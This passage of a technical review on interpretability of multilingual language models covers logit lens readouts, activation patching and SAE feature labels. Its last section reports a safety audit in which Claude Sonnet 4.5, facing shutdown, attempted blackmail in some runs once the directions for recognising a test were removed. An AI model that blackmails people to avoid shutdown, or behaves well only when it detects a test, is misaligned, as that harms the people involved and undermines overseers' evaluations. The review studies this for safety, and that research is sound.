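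Four measures summarise the results. Suppose that for a French prompt the logit lens gives English 50%, French 30% and Turkish 20%, while the representation probe gives French 60% and English and Turkish 20% each.

| Measure | Definition | Logit lens | Representation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How widely the probability is spread over the languages | 1.49 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Dominance | The probability of the top language | 50% | 60% |
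| Pivot rate | The share of prompts whose top language is not the task's language | counts as a pivot | does not count |
| Agreement | The share of prompts for which two methods have the same top language | no agreement | no agreement |

### More English in the readout, earlier mixing in the geometry

On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the representation probe, which favoured the language of the question. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, especially in the third quarter of the layers. In Apertus-8B, the most multilingual base model, both methods gave English little probability.

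The tuned lens also favoured the language of the question, but this supports the probe less than it seems to. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens, which tends to skip ahead to the output, partly replaces the intermediate language with the output language.

The methods also differ on where in the model languages mix. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, the representation probe's dominance fell sharply near the first layers and recovered from the middle layers onwards. In Apertus, it stayed low until late in the model. States from different languages therefore became hard to tell apart well before the logit lens readings changed. In OLMo-2, which was trained mostly in English, the languages instead stayed clearly separated through nearly all the layers.

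The representation probe still found some pivots to English. In Aya-23, these rose markedly but temporarily, and the output vocabulary cannot explain the rise because the probe does not use it. Llama-2's pivots went to both English and other languages, while Apertus's went almost entirely to other languages. Some of these pivots may be forced choices, because the probe picks the nearest cloud even when a state thoroughly mixes the languages, and that cloud need not belong to a language the model is using.

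Bayazit and colleagues also applied both methods to ten saved versions each of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, covering about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. They counted a pivot only if the other language had a probability of at least 60%. In OLMo-2, dominance under the representation probe was high from the first saved version, and there were few pivots. Under the logit lens, dominance rose over the first 20% to 30% of training, and the number of pivots was moderate and grew slowly. In Apertus, the results from both methods changed abruptly between 20% and 40% of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 90%.

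Agreement between the methods remained low throughout training in both models and was lowest in Apertus. The Apertus result shows why averages can mislead, because two methods can both yield little English and still give different languages for the same prompt. Instruction tuning, which later trains a model to follow requests, had much less effect than pretraining and did not consistently shift the readings towards English.

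None of this shows which method is right, because there is no known latent language to score them against. The logit lens measures which language's words score highest when the state is projected onto the vocabulary, and the representation probe measures which language's prompts produce similar states. An analyst can report both, but showing that the model uses either property requires an intervention, which Bayazit and colleagues did not attempt.

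### Moving a concept between prompts

Activation patching runs a model on two prompts and copies a hidden state from the first run into the second. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used it to test whether Llama-2-7B handles a concept separately from the language of its answer. One prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Each prompt began with five solved examples. The researchers copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

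| Layer of the copied state | Typical answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | *limone* | lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | *libro* | book | Italian |

The middle row shows that the output language enters the state before the concept. At those layers, the copied state already specified Italian but did not yet contain "book". The remaining layers then retrieved "lemon" from the second prompt and expressed it in Italian. A token readout could not have established this order because it mixes concept and language.

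Two accounts still fit the table. The concept and the language may be separate parts of the state, or the model may store a German "book" and translate it by a route specific to German and Italian. To separate the accounts, Dumas and colleagues copied states from a different position, the last token of the word to be translated, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through all later ones. They averaged the states for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

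average state = concept part + average of the language parts

and the concept survives the averaging. If the model had only language-specific versions of each concept, the average should have been a blur. In fact, averaging made the right Chinese word more probable. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain came from mixing languages. When the researchers inserted the averages into prompts that asked for a definition, the model's definitions were about as good as those it wrote for the word itself, or better.

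The gain from averaging also appeared in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B. The order in the table may be less general. The middle phase was weaker in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, which suggests that these models determine the language and the concept at overlapping depths. Dumas and colleagues also cite a parallel study of factual recall that found the opposite order. In a separate patching study, *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), the output's language and its part of speech switched at the same layer in Aya Expanse but were more separate in mGPT and Llama-3. The main experiments used easily pictured nouns, so they provide little evidence about words such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit* (the feeling of being alone in the woods), which have no ready equivalent in other languages.

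### Whether the shared concept is English

The averaging result counts against separate routes for every pair of languages, but both a shared space and translation through English predict it. If Llama-2 turned the German *Buch*, the Dutch *boek* and the Spanish *libro* into an internal English "book", their average would also contain "book", which the model could then translate into Chinese.

A later experiment in *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly by patching 256 pairs of concepts into 26 saved versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages. It compared two sources for each concept: an average over many language pairs that excluded English, and a single prompt that only copied an English word. If the model worked on English words internally, the English source should have performed best. It did at first when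 the output was English, but when the output was Russian or Chinese, it did no better than the non-English average, and sometimes worse. The comparison slightly favours the average, which drew on as many as 42 language pairs and so contained less noise. Still, the results don't support the claim that English is a necessary step in that model.

In the same experiment, native speakers checked the outputs and found that some improvements from averaging were changes in which meaning the model chose, which makes the benefit look smaller. The French *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". Without patching, the model sometimes answered "avocado", but with the averaged state it answered "attorney", because few of the other languages share the ambiguity. Patching also stopped the model from copying the French *tour* into English unchanged where the dictionary expected "tower". In such cases, the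 average supplied information missing from the original prompt rather than making the model better at translating.

Körner and colleagues also scored complete words, whereas Dumas and colleagues had added up the probabilities of first tokens, which other words can share. With patching, researchers don't need to read tokens at an intermediate layer, but they still need a sound way to score the final answer.

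### A causal map of the layers

*Language Defaults Before Content*, which tracked English grammatical words in translations into Nynorsk, bases its main conclusions on patching whole-sentence translations. The researchers looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, at one layer and only for the first generated token.

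Patching could improve a translation by supplying the sentence's content or a general instruction such as "write English". To tell these apart, the researchers tried three other vectors: a state from the successful translation of a different sentence, the average of all the successful states, and the difference between the successful and failing averages, which they added to the existing state. None of these contains the content of the sentence being translated. If they work as well as the matched state, the patch has supplied something general.

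Each output's score measured its overlap in characters and words with a correct English translation. When the successful prompt asked Gemma-3-4B for English, the improvement in this score rose sharply between layers 15 and 16, from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched state and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the state from a different sentence. The two averaged vectors had similar effects. Depending on the pair of directions, 68% to 94% of outputs were in English.

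Content began to matter one layer later. The test used four-choice reading questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Patching in the matched state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Patching in states from other questions never gave more than about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Patches that asked for a language other than English mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24, and less often. Switching from Khmer to Chinese succeeded in 44% of cases, from Nynorsk to Swedish in 12%, and from Ukrainian to Russian in 8%. The same order held in two other models:

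| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between closely related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The study interprets the first stage as a default to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, but the patching supports a narrower claim. The early switch used states from prompts that asked for English, so it shows that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for Russian or Chinese. It does not show that a model asked for Russian first prepares to write English. The evidence for that comes from the study's logit lens readings for Nynorsk. The extension to other Latin-script languages has even less support, because German was the only other target in the early group and appeared in only one pair.

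The results also seem to conflict with those of Dumas and colleagues, who could switch Llama-2's answers to Italian at earlier layers than they could change the concept. The two studies used different models, and one translated single words while the other translated sentences. In both, the second prompt still named its own target language, so later layers could read the language from that prompt. A patch that fails to switch the language may therefore mean that the model keeps the language information at another position. The study itself warns against treating a failed patch as proof that a signal is absent.

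### Language features that have no effect

In the same study, researchers tried to reproduce the switch to English in Gemma with SAE features. They chose features that were active for the relevant languages, checked them by hand, and added or removed them. With ordinary patches, 76% to 97% of the outputs were in English, compared with 0% to 5% with the chosen features. Using more features or four times the strength did not help.

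For closely related languages, by contrast, the 50 top-ranked features at layers 24 and 25 accounted for 91% to 95% of the direction separating Nynorsk from Swedish and Ukrainian from Russian. Changing these features did not switch the language either. A feature can therefore identify a language clearly without controlling it at that position, and a vector that does control the language may not break down into a few recognisable features.

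The negative results depend on the quality of the SAE. Its reconstruction error was 4% to 10% of the hidden states' length in Gemma, 27% to 55% in Qwen, and 45% to 74% in Llama. Because of the high error in Llama, the researchers did not run the test on that model. When a feature is missing in Qwen or Llama, the SAE may only have failed to capture it.

### Swapping "big" for "long"

Patching a whole hidden state moves everything in it. The swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* change only the part of the state that belongs to two chosen words. The Jacobian lens gives each token a direction in activation space. The Anthropic researchers measured how much of each of two such directions the hidden state contained and exchanged the amounts:

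new h = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the directions for the two words, and c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of each in h, chosen to fit h as closely as possible. For the Chinese prompt that asked for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the lens had returned "big" and "bigger". Exchanging the directions for these two English words with those for "long" and "longer" in this way changed the model's answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

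The result shows that the directions affect the answer, so the English words in the readout were more than a by-product of the lens. It is weaker evidence that the model was also working in English. The change lies along v₂ − v₁, the difference between the two directions, so anything the two words have in common cancels out, including any component that marks both "big" and "long" as English.

For example, in a toy model with the four axes "large", "long", "English" and "Chinese", the state (3, 0, 0, 0.8) contains the concept of largeness and a preference for Chinese, but no English. The best fit to this state uses 2 units of the direction for "big" and −1 unit of the direction for "long". Swapping these amounts subtracts 3 units of "big" and adds 3 units of "long", which turns the state into (0, 3, 0, 0.8).

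| Token | Direction | Score before the swap | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| long | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 大 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 长 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 3.8 |

The top answer changes from 大 to 长, as it did in Claude, although the state had no English component before or after the swap. A swap between two English words can therefore succeed in a space that has no preference for English. Repeating the swap with the directions for 大 and 长 would test whether the model relies on English-aligned directions. A much weaker effect would be evidence that it does, while an equal effect would mean the English names are incidental.

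Swaps are more reliable as tests of concepts. When the model had to work out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the correct new answer ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might itself contain some "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed "8".

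An analyst can learn much less from a failed swap than from a successful one. In another test, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in prompts about its properties, such as a country's capital. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, and swaps of number words failed most often. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the tokens for those numbers.

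### Reporting a language and writing in it

A readout can also contain the name of a language, such as "Spanish". This looks like direct evidence of the language the model is using. The Anthropic researchers tested what the name does by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages in various languages and four kinds of task. They then exchanged the direction for the passage's language with that for another. The results for a Spanish passage with "Spanish" swapped for "French" were typical:

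| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The passage in the last task contained an inserted French sentence. The model still detected that sentence after the swap, when the passage's supposed language was also French.

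"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four tasks, so a person reading them could not have told that the word mattered for the first two tasks and hardly at all for the others. The model evidently has more than one source of information about language, and it uses the direction for "Spanish" to name the language or reason about it. The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still draw on the unaltered Spanish passage when it continued the text. The passage was also unaltered when the model named the language, but its answer still followed the swap.

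For an analyst studying latent language, the word "Spanish" and a list of Spanish words are therefore evidence for different things. The name may show that the model can report the language, but to find out whether the model will write in it, the analyst needs to let the model write after an intervention.

### What lies outside the token directions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also measured how much of a concept the token directions capture. The researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, took the hidden state just before its reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector as a sum of up to 16 token directions with positive weights. This approximation accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

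To test the token-aligned part of the concept vectors separately from the remainder, researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then swapped in a different item using only one of the two parts, scaled to the same size each time. The new item reached the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials with the token-aligned part, 5% with the remainder, and 88% with the plain Jacobian-lens directions. The small part of the vector that a readout can reveal therefore matters most when the model has to name a concept.

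The remainder mattered more in two-step reasoning. For each unstated intermediate concept, the researchers averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied it in different ways. This time they allowed up to 25 token directions, which held 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the token-aligned part redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the concept's token directions at their original values throughout the run. So most of the remainder's effect came from later layers using it to write the concept back into the token directions. An analyst who reads a single layer could miss a concept that becomes readable a few layers later.

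The exact share of variance depends on the method. There are more token directions than dimensions in the hidden state, so almost any vector could look token-aligned if the method used enough of them. The researchers based the limits of 16 and 25 on how many directions they found to be meaningfully active at once. Token directions can also play a large role while accounting for a small share of variance. When the researchers removed the ten strongest token directions at each position over a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 classified sentiment about as well as before, but its translations became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

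Even so, the list of tokens leaves out most of a concept's representation, so an empty readout does not show that the concept is absent. For example, to continue text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has written on each line. Across eleven passages, Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right place, yet the readouts contained essentially no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readouts of the same text, at twenty positions in one passage, and the model answered "46". Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks.

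## Labelling single features by their top tokens

An SAE feature has the same readout on every prompt, unlike a hidden state, so researchers can label it once and reuse the label. Public directories such as Neuronpedia publish labels for the features of several open models. Many users read only the label, so an error in it affects their later analyses of the feature. In multilingual models, these errors often involve language. A feature that responds to Vietnamese text may have English top tokens, or a label may name a concept that the feature tracks better in some languages than in others.

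### Writing a label

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels based on what a feature does to the output with labels based on the texts that activate it. For the first kind, they projected each feature's decoder direction d onto the vocabulary, applying the model's final normalisation first:

token scores = W_U norm(d)

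A feature directly promotes its top tokens and suppresses its bottom tokens. The researchers gave the top 50 and bottom 50 to GPT-4o mini, which wrote a short description of each feature. A person could write a better description, but writing them by hand for millions of features is impractical.

Some researchers leave out the normalisation step. In most models, this step multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight, which can change the order of the tokens. Two analysts may therefore get slightly different lists for the same feature if only one of them applies it.

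The usual alternative to vocabulary projection is to run the model on a large text collection, find the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common. This takes far more computation than projection, which is a single matrix multiplication. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried a third method, which includes the feature's indirect effects. They forced the feature to a high value on 32 random passages and listed the tokens whose logits changed most.

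The text that activates a feature can differ in meaning from the text the feature promotes. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but strengthening it promoted the concept of war. Together, these observations suggest a more specific label, "war" as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

### Testing a label on inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the steering test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model under study continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge model was given the label and the three sets of texts and picked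 the set that best matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test, while labels from projected tokens generally did better on the steering test. The differences reached 15 to 30 percentage points. For single neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, labels from activating texts passed the input test in 85.6% of cases, compared with 71.2% for labels from projected tokens. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, labels from projected tokens passed the steering test in 56.5% of cases, compared with 49.2% for labels from activating texts.

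Combining the three methods gave the best results overall. In Gemma-2, the combined labels scored 6 to 10 points higher on both tests than labels from the best single method. The best steering scores were still only about 66% for residual-stream features and 45% to 50% for feed-forward features. Projected labels were also worse in early layers, as expected from the logit lens's problems there.

These scores are more encouraging than the small overlap that Lee and colleagues found between a feature's top tokens and the tokens the feature promoted. The steering test is easier to pass, because a label such as "animals" can match a text about horses that contains none of the top tokens. Its results are also noisy and depend on the prompt given to the model that writes the labels.

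The researchers then compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the projected label was a broader version of the other, and for another 23, the labels described different but compatible aspects. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Since these labels had passed both tests, disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

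Projected tokens can also help find inputs that activate features that seem never to be active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features from Gemma-2 2B and built prompts from their top and bottom tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the feed-forward ones. In most successful cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. A feature can therefore look dead because the text collection lacked the right input, and this risk is greater if the collection is mostly English.

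Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, used four scores to separate the ways in which a label can fail:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether texts written from the label activate the feature more than ordinary texts do |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural texts that express the concept activate the feature more than other texts do |
| Purity | Whether strong activations occur only with the concept |
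| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept more often |

Faithfulness is the largest increase in the share of outputs about the concept, divided by the largest increase possible. If 10% of outputs mention the concept with the feature switched off and 40% do at the best setting, the score is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

One feature in the study responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". The label had low clarity because a model given the word "belt" will write about belts instead of using the expression. Vocabulary projection is prone to the same error because no single token covers the whole expression.

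One of the best results on the input test looks weaker when the labels are judged by the four scores. For the Llama-3.1 8B Instruct neurons, one system wrote several candidate labels for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. These labels passed the input test in 89.8% of cases, more than any other method's. When Puri and colleagues examined labels from the same system for 1,000 neurons, many had low purity, meaning the neurons were also strongly active on unrelated text. The 10% of labels that best predicted activations had slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the rest but lower purity. Purity also depends on the texts used to measure it. Puri and colleagues used the Pile, which is mostly English, so a high purity score would be weak evidence that a feature is inactive on unrelated Thai text.

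### Features tied to one language

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called SAE-LAPE to find language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers used public SAEs trained on the output of each feed-forward block, with 131,072 features for each of the model's 16 layers. They ran 1,000 to 3,000 examples in each of 15 languages through the model and recorded how often each feature was active. They counted a feature as language-specific if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and its rate in every other language was less than half as high. Of about two million features, 540 qualified, most of them in the middle and late layers.

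They then multiplied the features' directions by the unembedding matrix. Features from shallower layers tended to have generic top tokens, often English or from a mixture of languages, while those from deeper layers increasingly had top tokens in their own language. In the last layer, one Vietnamese feature had top tokens such as *tầm*, *lợi* and *chứng*, and another had parts of Vietnamese names, such as *Quảng* and *Ninh*. But the top tokens of a third Vietnamese feature in that layer included the English words "variation", "appearance" and "knowledge".

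A feature tied to one language can get an English label because its encoder determines when it is active and its decoder determines its top tokens. Suppose a feature in the three-axis model is active only when the Chinese coordinate is above 0.5, and its decoder direction is (1, 0.1, 0). Its readout scores are 1.1 for "big" and 1 for 大, so it is labeled "big", although it may never be active on English text. Adding this direction to the state (3, 0.5, 0.8) raises the logit of "big" from 3.5 to 4.6 and that of 大 from 3.8 to 4.8, so the model would still write 大.

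Several other things push labels towards English. A feature in an early layer may act mostly through later layers, which turn its contribution into words of the right language, a step the readout does not capture. Llama 3.2 1B's tokenizer also lacks complete tokens for many Korean, Japanese and Chinese words, so the list may contain fragments instead. A person or model summarising ten tokens will probably rely on the ones it recognises.

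Labels based on activating texts avoid these problems but can miss many of the texts that activate a feature. Andrylie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a label for each feature from the 40 passages that activated it most, then tested whether another model could use the label to distinguish activating texts from non-activating ones. On average, 85% of the texts that the model classified as activating were correct, but it found only 64% of all activating texts.

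One Thai feature in layer 5 was active in 1,997 Thai examples, but its label described it as the word "Thailand" and related words in many languages. The text that activated it most was an Italian sentence about Thai invasions of Cambodia. The feature was active in every text where the label predicted it would be, but these were only 8% of the texts that activated it. The strongest examples did not show the feature's weaker but much more common activity on ordinary Thai.

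To find out what the features do, the researchers steered with all of a language's features at once, adding them at every position. The model otherwise tended to write in English, but with steering it often switched to the chosen language. In some outputs it wrote program code in English and only the comments and quoted text in the new language. Stronger steering caused more switches but also more incoherent text. In the Gemma experiments described in the previous section, intervening on features that identified a language did not switch the output language. Those experiments changed far fewer layers and only one position, so the two results are compatible.

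The label "language-specific" still describes when these features are active better than it describes their effects. Andrylie and colleagues tested the model on XWinograd, a set of two-choice questions about what a pronoun refers to. Suppressing the Portuguese features in all layers reduced its accuracy in English from 81% to 51%, about the level of guessing. Suppressing the French features had almost no effect. Suppressing the Portuguese features in all but the first three and last two layers reduced English accuracy only to 79%.

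### Which layers share features between languages

The findings so far come from models that other organisations had trained, mostly on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own small models so that they could vary the mix of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one further model had no English. They trained all the tokenizers on evenly balanced text, so differences between the models should reflect their training data.

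A cross-layer transcoder is similar to an SAE but reproduces the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and helps reconstruct the output of that layer's block and every later block. A feature therefore has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to, and each direction can be projected onto the vocabulary separately.

For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues counted how many text sequences in each language activated it and calculated the entropy of the languages' shares, scaled from 0 to 1. A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if its activations are split evenly between two, and 1 if they are split evenly among all five.

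In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This pattern held for every mixture, including the one without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't require English, but the mixture affected which languages shared them. As the proportion of English rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones increased from 77% to 84%. The rise and fall in the score also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, but not in models with only four layers.

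Andrylie and colleagues found fewer language-specific features in early layers, but the two studies looked for different kinds of features. Many of the early features that Harrasse and colleagues found in only one language corresponded to single tokens. Andrylie and colleagues' method, SAE-LAPE, would discard most of these because it requires a feature to be active in 98% of a language's texts, and few tokens appear in that many.

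In the late layers, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. Setting one language's late-layer features to zero and adding another's moved the right word in the new language much higher in the ranking, but moving it to first place usually took further changes. English had fewer of these high-frequency features than the other languages, perhaps because it is the model's default. An analyst who infers the language from labelled features may therefore find a clear "Arabic" feature for an Arabic text but no equivalent for an English one.

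A feature's layer is a rough guide to how much weight to give the language of its top tokens. In the middle layers, features are mostly shared across languages and English words may simply be the nearest in the vocabulary, so an English top token is weak evidence that a feature is specific to English. The language of the top tokens is more informative in the last few layers.

### One sentence in two scripts

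A feature that several languages share may not be equally reliable in all of them. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with Serbian, which uses both Latin and Cyrillic script. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so a sentence can change script without changing its wording or meaning.

Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Each sentence had a paraphrase checked by native speakers. Karne ran all of these texts through Gemma-3-27B, recorded which SAE features were active at the last token, and measured the overlap between two texts as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The average overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed and 0.50 when the language changed from Serbian to Russian. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases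 had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

Karne then selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which suggests that they respond to meaning. The features' published labels on Neuronpedia also had to describe content, such as "diseases and conditions", rather than a language or script. Karne counted a miss when a feature was inactive for another version of the same sentence.

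| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, and Serbian in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin script. For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active for a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Miss rates were higher for text that was probably rarer in the training data, since English is the most common on the web and Serbian Cyrillic the rarest.

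The comparison with English overstates the gap because Karne chose features that were already active for the English and Russian sentences, which favours those languages. This choice favours neither Serbian script over the other, so the difference between them is the stronger finding. Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same ratio at every layer, and Cyrillic had more misses for every topic. The ratio also grew with depth in Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-1B. For unrelated sentences, the features were inactive in 77% to 96% of cases, so they were not active on everything.

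A miss can occur even when the model registered the concept. The study looked only at the last token, so a feature that was active earlier in the sentence would still count as a miss. A more general feature may also have been active instead. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that the labels described the features' strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the others, the feature had responded to something in the English and Russian versions that its label did not mention.

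These labels came from activating texts, so the study does not directly test vocabulary projection, but its results probably apply to projected labels too. When Karne repeated the analysis without selecting features by their labels, the Cyrillic-to-Latin ratios were similar, which suggests that the problem lies in the features. A label written from top tokens would have the same gap, and the gap would be even harder to notice because the tokens do not show which texts activate the feature.

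### Checking one Vietnamese feature

Feature 111142 in layer 14 of Llama 3.2 1B is one of the Vietnamese features that Andrylie and colleagues found. Seven of its top ten tokens are spellings of "than". The other three are *niż*, *än* and *než*, which mean "than" in Polish, Swedish and Czech. In Vietnamese, *than* means "coal", but the other three tokens make comparison the better reading. From the tokens alone, a reasonable first label would be "the comparison word 'than', mostly in English".

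The next check is which texts activate the feature. It should include weak activations, to avoid the mistake in the "Thailand" label. The Vietnamese word for "than" is *hơn*, so four kinds of sentence can separate three possible explanations:

| Sentence | Responds to comparisons | Responds to Vietnamese | Responds to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English with "than" | active | inactive | active |
| English without "than" | inactive | inactive | inactive |
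| Vietnamese with *hơn* | active | active | active |
| Vietnamese without *hơn* | inactive | active | active |

For the last row, the selection rule is enough to rule out the first explanation, so the first label does not describe the feature's input. To qualify, the feature had to be active in at least 98% of the Vietnamese examples, far more than are likely to contain a comparison.

Testing the feature on English sentences with "than" would distinguish the other two. The feature could fire on these sentences and still pass the selection rule, because "than" is rare enough to keep the feature's overall rate in English low. The SAE's training text also gives a reason to suspect that the feature responds to both. It was 74% English, and the rest was German, French, Spanish and Italian. With little or no Vietnamese to learn from, the SAE may have learned a direction for comparisons that Vietnamese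 hidden states also activate. The feature would then be evidence about the SAE more than about how the model handles Vietnamese.

The third check is steering, which Andrylie and colleagues did with all the Vietnamese features at once. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. At the lowest steering strength, suppressing the features raised perplexity by 9.0 for Vietnamese (from 44.9), by 5.8 for Turkish, and by at most 2.9 for any other language. This shows that the features as a group matter mainly for Vietnamese, but it doesn't show what feature 111142 contributes.

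An analyst could isolate the feature's effect on output with the steering test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, strengthening this feature and two random ones separately while the model continues a set of text openings. Some openings should be in Vietnamese, since the feature is normally active there. If words for "than" become more common in several languages, the first label was right about the output. If Vietnamese words in general become more common, the top tokens were misleading. If the texts look no different from those for the random features, the feature may identify Vietnamese without affecting what the model writes.

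Until someone runs that test, a more accurate label would be "active throughout Vietnamese text; top tokens mean 'than'; effect on output unknown".

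## Token readouts in safety audits

Safety auditors look for behaviour that a model's developer would want to prevent, such as deception, and for reasons to distrust behaviour that looks good. The model's text may contain no sign of either. For example, a model might behave well because it recognises a test, but not mention this. Auditors therefore search token readouts for concepts that the model is using but has not written down, usually by looking for particular words. Whether they find these concepts depends on the model, the lens and the language of the words they look for.

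### Signs that a model recognises a test

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes some of the most detailed audits of this kind. One tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would resort to blackmail. The model played an assistant with access to a company's email, and the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the assistant down that day.

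The researchers applied the Jacobian lens to the prompt, before the model had written anything. The readouts at the emails about the affair included "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first piece of "blackmail". Those at the announcement of the shutdown included "threat" and "survival". Readouts early in the prompt also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had detected that the set-up was artificial.

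To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers collected tokens that clearly referred to a test or an invented situation. Their list has 28 entries, all English words or fragments, such as "benchmark", "mock" and "hypoth". They removed the directions for these tokens from the hidden states in the middle layers and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

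| | Unaltered model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

In most of the altered runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons. The researchers concluded that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour, though not the only one.

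*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out a confound. Removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and writing "this is a test" in its reasoning influences what the model does next. The intervention may therefore have worked partly by changing the words in the reasoning. One control would be to ban the 28 tokens from the output without changing the hidden states. If blackmail rose by the same amount, the experiment would provide little evidence about silent recognition.

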